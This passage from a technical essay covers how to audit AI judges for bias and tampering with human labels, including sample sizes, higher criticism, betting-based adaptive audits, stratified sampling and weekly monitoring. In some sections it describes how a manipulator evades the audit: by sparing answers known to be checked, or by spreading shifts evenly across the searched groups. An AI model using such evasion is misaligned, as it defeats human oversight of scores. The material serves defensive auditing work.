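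The variance test also requires a reliable earlier value. If the auditor has to estimate it from a previous sample of the same size, detecting the rise to 1.1 takes more than 3,000 labels in each sample. Less careful raters or a harder set of answers would also raise the variance. Sample variances fluctuate more if errors have heavier tails than a normal curve, as when the judge is usually close but occasionally far off. With a kurtosis of 6 instead of the normal curve's 3, detecting the same rise takes about 3,900 labels rather than 1,600.

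For rare and very large shifts, the evidence lies in a few extreme values of D. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for this situation from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share that chance would produce. At a significance level α, the comparison is

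√n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Higher criticism evaluates this formula at every α up to some limit and takes the largest value. For an AI judge, each labelled answer gets its own p-value, which is the probability that the untouched judge would exceed the human score by at least as much. If eight of 200 labelled answers have p-values below 0.01, when chance would produce two on average, the formula gives 4.3 at α = 0.01. The test needs a somewhat higher threshold than a test at a single α, because the largest of many values is often high by chance.

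Donoho and Jin show that the method works whenever any test could, in the limit of very large samples. Let the share of changed items be n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, which makes them too rare to affect the average noticeably. Let the shift be √(2r ln n) standard deviations of the noise. Detection is possible if r is above the detection boundary

ρ(β) = β − ½ for β up to ¾

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β above ¾

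Below this boundary, every test fails, including the likelihood ratio test, which requires knowing how many items changed and by how much. Higher criticism does not need that information. When β is above ¾, only the most extreme values are informative, and a test of the largest D has the same boundary. When β is lower, there are more changed items with smaller shifts, and counting moderately large values works better than using the maximum. With 1,000 labels of which ten are changed, β is ⅔ and the boundary is at about 1.5 standard deviations. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theory describes the limit as n grows. At 1,000 labels, even the likelihood ratio test needs a larger shift to reach 80% power.

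For small shifts, no test that uses only the D values can do much better than a test of their average. If 5% of the answers gain half a point and σ_D is 1, the likelihood ratio test needs only about 12% fewer labels.

When the shift is large, checking individual answers can take far fewer labels than testing the average. Suppose the judge is more precise, with a σ_D of 0.5, and 500 of the 100,000 answers gain 2 points. A test of the average would need about 19,600 labels. If D follows a normal curve, only about three unchanged answers in 100,000 would have a D above 2, while half of the changed ones would. The auditor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as one labelled answer has a D above 2. With about 640 labels, this rule has 80% power and a false alarm rate of 2%.

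That false alarm rate depends on the untouched judge's errors following a normal curve. If the judge instead overrates one answer in 1,000 by more than 2 points, the same rule raises a false alarm in 47% of audits. Higher criticism has the same weakness, because Donoho and Jin calculate its p-values from a known distribution of errors. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the problem for other distributions of errors, but the auditor still has to know which one applies. An earlier sample of human labels can't measure the rate of such rare errors precisely enough. If 1,000 earlier labels contained no D above 2, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, a hundred times what the normal curve implies.

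### Betting against suspected groups

Many auditors label a few answers, notice something odd, label more answers like those, and stop when they are convinced. Ordinary tests aren't valid when used this way, for the same reason that Li's repeated tests raised so many false alarms. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that remains valid however the auditor chooses the items and whenever the auditor stops.

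The audit works as a series of bets. It tests the claim that the AI system meets a standard of accuracy, say 85%, in every group that makes up at least 5% of the items. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. In each round, the auditor picks a suspected group, draws a random item from it and has it labelled. The stake grows if the system was wrong on that item and shrinks if it was right. For example, a bet that a group's accuracy is 60% multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, after an error and by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, after a correct answer. If the group's accuracy is exactly 85%, the gains and losses balance, because 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1. If it is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

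The stake is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 if the claim is true, whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping. Ville's inequality implies that, if the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, without correcting for checking the stake after every label or for switching between groups.

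The stake grows faster when the group's accuracy is lower. If the accuracy is 60%, the bet above reaches 20 after about 16 labels on average. If it is 75%, the same bet slowly loses money, and a bet designed for 75% takes about 89 labels to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor learn the failure rate during the audit and split the stake among bets that start at different points, so that losses from early bad guesses don't ruin the later bets.

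The first experiment used 448 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In the faulty versions of the system, accuracy on chemistry fell below the 85% standard, to 25–40% in the worst version and 60–77% in the mildest. One auditor trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict where the system would fail, using up to 250 labels. The version of this auditor that learned the failure rate and spread its stake detected the most faults, and did much better than auditors that sampled evenly across subjects or fixed their strategy after 30 labels.

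Audits with about 20 observations succeeded under favourable conditions. The auditor that finished in as few as 15 to 25 already knew which questions were affected and labelled only those. Each verdict was also either right or wrong, and the system was failing often when it should have been right at least 85% of the time. An auditor who correctly suspects that a judge has a half-point shift on one topic, with a σ_D of 1, could expect to need about 24 labels from that topic on average. But an auditor who doesn't know which of 20 topics is affected might divide the stake equally among them. The share on the affected topic then has to grow 400-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 48 labels from that topic, in addition to those collected from the other 19.

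The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts such as housing problems or drug use from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. With a standard of 83% and a limit of 400 labels, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and again needed the fewest labels of any method that wasn't given them in advance. The targets were common in both experiments, since 11 of the 28 categories here were below the standard and chemistry made up 42% of the questions in the first. A corrupted group that made up only 5% of the data would be harder to find.

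### When the search finds nothing

Zhou and colleagues test a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will eventually settle on a bad group. If the test rejects this claim, the system passes the audit. They prove that no valid test can reliably reject it before the auditor has used up a budget of labels fixed in advance (40 in most of their experiments), because until then the strategy might still find a bad group. After that, the auditor bets that the chosen groups meet the standard.

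In the first experiment, weak auditors often passed faulty systems. These passes were statistically correct, because a pass meant only that those auditors would not find a fault. A pass is evidence about all groups only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a bad group, given enough labels, whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues list methods with this property, such as random sampling combined with a suitable learning algorithm. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited labels and doesn't specify how many are enough.

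The chance of finding a manipulation depends heavily on which groups the auditor searches. With 1,200 labels, the search through 20 topics has an 80% chance of finding a half-point shift that affects all the answers on one topic. Suppose the manipulator instead adds half a point to the same number of answers, all containing a certain phrase that is equally common in every topic. Each topic's average then moves by only 0.025 points, and the search raises an alarm in about 6% of audits, compared with 5% for an untouched judge. A manipulator who knows the auditor's list of groups can choose answers that are spread evenly across them in this way.

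An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which groups the search covered, how many labels came from each, and the smallest shift it could have detected in each. For 20 topics with 60 labels each, that shift is half a point. With ten labels each, it is 1.2 points, so finding nothing is weak evidence that even the topics searched are uncorrupted.

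## Choosing which items people label, and when

Every sample size above assumes that the judge treats the labelled answers like all the others. If a manipulator knows which answers people will check and doesn't manipulate the judge on those, a test raises an alarm only at its 5% false alarm rate, however large the sample.

The test also weakens if the manipulator knows only some of the labelled answers. Suppose they add 0.2 points to every score except on a share g of the labelled answers, which they recognise and leave alone. The average D in the sample rises by only 0.2 × (1 − g), so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g)². If the manipulator recognises half of the labelled answers, the power of a test with 200 labels falls from 81% to 29%. If they recognise 90%, it falls to 6%. In the 90% case, average correction also fails, because it subtracts about 0.02 points instead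 of 0.2. The corrected average stays 0.18 too high, and its confidence interval is no wider than usual.

The judge can treat the sample differently even if nobody has leaked the list of sampled answers. Its operator can recognise the 200 answers if the auditor sends them back for scoring from a separate account or reuses them every month. It is safer to let the judge score everything first and store the scores where its operator can't edit them. The auditor then draws a random sample from all the scored answers and compares people's labels with the stored scores.

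Orange County, California, uses public dice rolls to start the random draw of ballots for its election audits. It publishes the resulting number, called the seed, on a page titled *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, along with the name of the program that turns the seed into a list of ballots, so observers can reproduce the sample. A team testing an AI judge could publish its own seed and program so outsiders could check that nobody had picked convenient answers for people to label.

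### Labels for tuning and labels for testing

The audit sample also has to stay separate from the labels a team uses to develop the judge, because a judge tuned on the audited answers can pass the audit even if it is biased on other answers.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) scored 540 generated texts for faithfulness to a set of given facts, and used these labels to refine the instructions for a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on 108 others held out of the tuning. With the same final instructions, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 and 0.711, so the held-out texts weren't harder for every judge. Chance may still explain part of DeepSeek's fall, because its rate of exact agreement dropped from 54.8% to 48.1%, which is only about 1.3 standard errors with so few held-out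 texts.

Arawjo advises teams to split off the tuning data at random before anyone looks at it, or to collect it in a pilot study. If the judge then performs poorly on the study's labels, the team may improve it but should validate the new version on other held-out data. Setting aside 50 of 200 labels for tuning raises the minimum detectable shift only from 0.20 to 0.23.

### Labels from the domain where people use the judge

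A judge's agreement with people can hold on a benchmark while falling by up to 27.9 percentage points in another domain, as Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026). No number of benchmark labels would reveal such a fall, but a few labels from the affected domain would. Count each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0, and suppose that the auditor knows the earlier agreement rate and that the standard deviation per item is 0.45. The number of labels needed is then

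n = (2.8 × 0.45 / 0.279)² ≈ 20

This is approximate because the sample is so small. If agreement fell from 83% to 55%, an exact test on 20 labels would detect the fall about 75% of the time. An auditor who also had to estimate the earlier rate would need about 41 labels from the domain from before the change and 41 from after it. Where the labels come from matters far more than how many there are, since 10,000 benchmark labels would not reveal the fall at all.

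### Sampling each group separately

To be sure of getting enough labels from a domain, an auditor can divide the collection into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. This is stratified sampling. If some groups get more than their share of the labels, the auditor has to weight each group's average D by the group's share of the whole collection:

estimated bias = Σ (N_h / N) × (average D in group h)

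The variance of this estimate is Σ (N_h / N)² × σ_h² / n_h, where N_h is the number of items in group h, N is the number in the whole collection, n_h is the number of labels in group h, and σ_h is the noise in that group.

Weighting can greatly change a judge's measured agreement with people. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. A person then labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed, so disagreements made up half of the labelled responses but 8.4% of the full set. After weighting, one judge agreed with the person on 91.4% of verdicts. The published figures imply that its agreement would have been about 76% without weights.

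Some teams care more about similar precision in every group than about an accurate average. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), people checked 15 items from each of nine models for every kind of score. This tests the judge equally on strong and weak models, but the paper notes that the unweighted results describe the validation sample, not the judge's average agreement over all the output.

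To estimate an average, the simplest plan is to label items from each group in proportion to the group's size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on data that people had already labelled in full, using only the labels each plan would have collected. On three collections of human preferences, grouping items by the judge's score and sampling them this way cut the squared error of the estimated average human score by 7 to 38%. Adding the best possible straight-line adjustment for the judge's scores would have cut the remaining error by only 1 to 3.5%.

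They also tried giving more labels to groups where the automatic scorer's confidence seemed lower. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scorer rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported by the cited evidence, so the plan cut that group from 25 labels to five, but people rejected 23% of those answers. Better estimates of where human scores vary can help. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a plan based on such estimates had 84% of the squared error of a simple random sample, compared with 91% for proportional sampling. But Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling.

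Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, explain why misplaced confidence does so much damage. An answer with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times if the auditor draws it, so one large error can greatly change the estimate. To reduce this risk, they mix the confidence-based plan with uniform random sampling. Mixing also helps in an audit for tampering, because if the judge's confidence determines which answers people check, they will be less likely to check the errors a tampered judge makes confidently.

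### Fewer labels where the judge was reliable

Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items. The judge's scores explain 80% of the variance in human scores in one group (ρ² = 0.8) and 30% in the other, and the study needs the precision of 200 human labels. If people label a share p_s of group s, which has N_s of the N items, the design is precise enough when

1 + Σ (N_s / N) × (1/p_s − 1) × (1 − ρ_s²) ≤ N / 200

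The right side is 1,000/200, or 5. With 33 labels in the reliable group and 61 in the other, the left side is 1 + 0.5 × 14.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 7.2 × 0.7, or about 4.9, so 94 labels give about the same precision as 200. This split needs the fewest labels because each group's sampling rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ_s²), which is 0.45 for the reliable group and 0.84 for the other.

| Design | Labels in the reliable group | Labels in the other group | Total |
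|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest split | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Same rate in both groups | 50 | 51 | 101 |
| Kim's example of a poor split | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| Human labels without a judge | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Most of the saving comes from using the judge's scores. The uneven split saves only seven more labels. The largest saving Kim reports from an uneven split is 12.9%, for groups with ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.1.

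This small saving comes from giving fewer labels to the group where the judge used to be reliable, which makes tampering there harder to find. With 33 of the 94 labels, the minimum detectable shift in that group is 0.49 standard deviations of the group's noise, compared with 0.36 in the other group, which gets 61. Dividing the labels equally would give 0.41 in both.

Measured in points, the comparison can reverse, because a reliable judge has less noise. If human scores vary equally in both groups and the judge is still as reliable as before, the two shifts are 0.22 standard deviations of the human scores in the reliable group and 0.30 in the other. A small uniform shift is then easier to detect in the reliable group, but rare tampering is harder to find there because people label fewer items. If someone changes ten of the 500 answers in a group, the sample misses all ten 50% of the time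 in the reliable group and 27% of the time in the other.

The plan also relies on old measurements of reliability. If ρ² in the reliable group has since fallen to 0.3, the 94 labels have an effective sample size of only 118, while 101 labels spread evenly would have one of 138. A team worried about tampering should therefore be willing to collect the seven extra labels.

### A minimum for every group, or more where errors do harm

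Proportional sampling leaves small groups with few labels. Suppose the 100,000 answers in the running example are 60% general questions, 25% coding, 10% law and 5% medicine. The table compares four ways to divide 200 labels, assuming σ_D is 1 in every topic. The last three columns give minimum detectable shifts, and the overall figure uses the weighted average.

| Plan | General / coding / law / medicine | Overall | Law | Medicine |
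|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 120 / 50 / 20 / 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| At least 30 per topic | 99 / 41 / 30 / 30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Equal numbers | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Four times as many for medicine | 29 / 29 / 28 / 114 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A minimum of 30 labels per topic barely weakens the overall check and greatly improves the check on medicine. It suits a team that doesn't know where trouble will appear. But the minimum has to be large enough to reveal the shifts that matter. Liu and colleagues require only two labels per group, which is enough to calculate a spread but here can reveal only shifts of about two points or more. They also show that using too many groups can increase error. On one collection with 100 labels, dividing each of four task types into ten score ranges made 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels. Using five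 ranges instead of ten gave a smaller error.

A team can collect extra labels for a topic where it knows errors would do more harm. For each topic, it can choose L, the largest shift it is willing to miss, and collect 7.85 × σ_D² / L² labels. If it is willing to miss a shift of 0.5 points in most topics but only 0.25 in medicine, it needs about 126 labels for medicine and 31 for each other topic, or about 220 in total. The last row of the table scales this plan down to 200. The plan estimates the overall average less precisely, because only 29 labels come from the general questions that make up most of the collection.

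### Checking every week

A judge that passes an audit in March may change in April, so many teams collect labels continuously. With 50 labels a week and a σ_D of 1, a test detects a bias of 0.2 only 29% of the time. Pooling four weeks gives 200 labels and raises the detection rate to 81%.

Running four separate weekly tests is worse. There is a 75% chance that at least one detects the bias, but an unbiased judge also has a 19% chance of failing at least one. Over a year of weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

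A team can avoid this by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing the 5% among them. The next table shows this approach for 2,600 labels a year.

| Tests per year | Labels per test | False alarm rate per test | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 12 | 217 | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 650 | 1.25% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 5% | 0.05 |

Less frequent tests detect smaller biases but leave a bad judge in use for longer. The figures also assume the bias lasts for the whole period. If a shift of 0.2 begins halfway through a four-week period, the pooled average moves by only 0.1, and a 5% test detects it 29% of the time.

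Sequential tests, such as the betting test described earlier, let a team check after every label while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose that limit is 5%, the bets are designed for a shift of 0.2 in either direction, and D is normally distributed with σ_D = 1. If the shift really is 0.2, the betting test detects it within 200 labels about 66% of the time, compared with 81% for a single test at 200 labels, and it needs about 270 labels for 80% power. If the judge has moved by 0.6, the same bets raise an alarm after about 38 labels on average, within the first week, when a team on a fixed four-week schedule would not yet have run a test.

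Li's monitoring system has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items and uses a sequential test to detect changes. On unchanged streams, the test raised a false alarm about 3% of the time, below its 10% limit. The test's power depended on how much rescoring the judge did. With 50 labelled items and one rescoring for every 20 new answers, the test detected the switch between two Gemini models in 7% of runs. With 200 labelled items and one rescoring for every five answers, it detected it in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, typically about 500 to 555 answers after the switch.

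People label a fixed set only once, so a team can check the judge against it often. But its items become familiar to anyone who can see the judge's inputs, and it can't reveal a change that affects only kinds of answers missing from the set. Li adds that if people's standards change, the set becomes less informative until the team refreshes it. A team that rescores a fixed set every week therefore also needs a fresh random sample from time to time.

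Ordinary confidence intervals can also miss the true average too often when early labels guide later sampling. Liu and colleagues tested plans that used the first labels to decide where to collect the rest, then pooled all the labels. For the 19 question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average in only 88 to 94% of runs. A team that samples this way needs a method designed for it, or a new sample for the final estimate.

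### Two ways to spend 200 labels

Suppose a team has 200 labels for a single audit of the running example. If it is worried about a uniform shift, perhaps because the provider has just upgraded the judge, it should draw all 200 items at random from the whole collection. It can then detect a shift of 0.20 points. But the sample will contain only about ten medical answers, so a shift confined to medicine would have to reach 0.89 points to be detected.

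If medicine is the main worry, the team can label a separate sample of the 5,000 medical answers and use the remaining labels on a random sample of answers from the other topics.

| Medical answers labelled | Other answers labelled | Detectable shift in the overall average | Detectable shift in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | About 190 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
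| 200 | 0 | Not tested | 0.20 |

An equal split is a reasonable choice for a team that worries mostly about medicine but still wants some check on everything else. It cuts the detectable shift in medicine by more than two-thirds and raises the detectable shift overall by about a third. If the team runs both tests and wants a combined false alarm rate of 5%, the detectable shifts rise to 0.29 overall and 0.31 in medicine.

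With the equal split, the unweighted average of all 200 labels would still reveal a uniform shift of 0.20, because every label moves by that amount. But a shift of 0.40 in medicine alone would also move the unweighted average by 0.20. To tell the two apart, the team has to compare medicine with the other topics. With 100 labels on each side, it can reliably detect a difference of 0.40 points or more.
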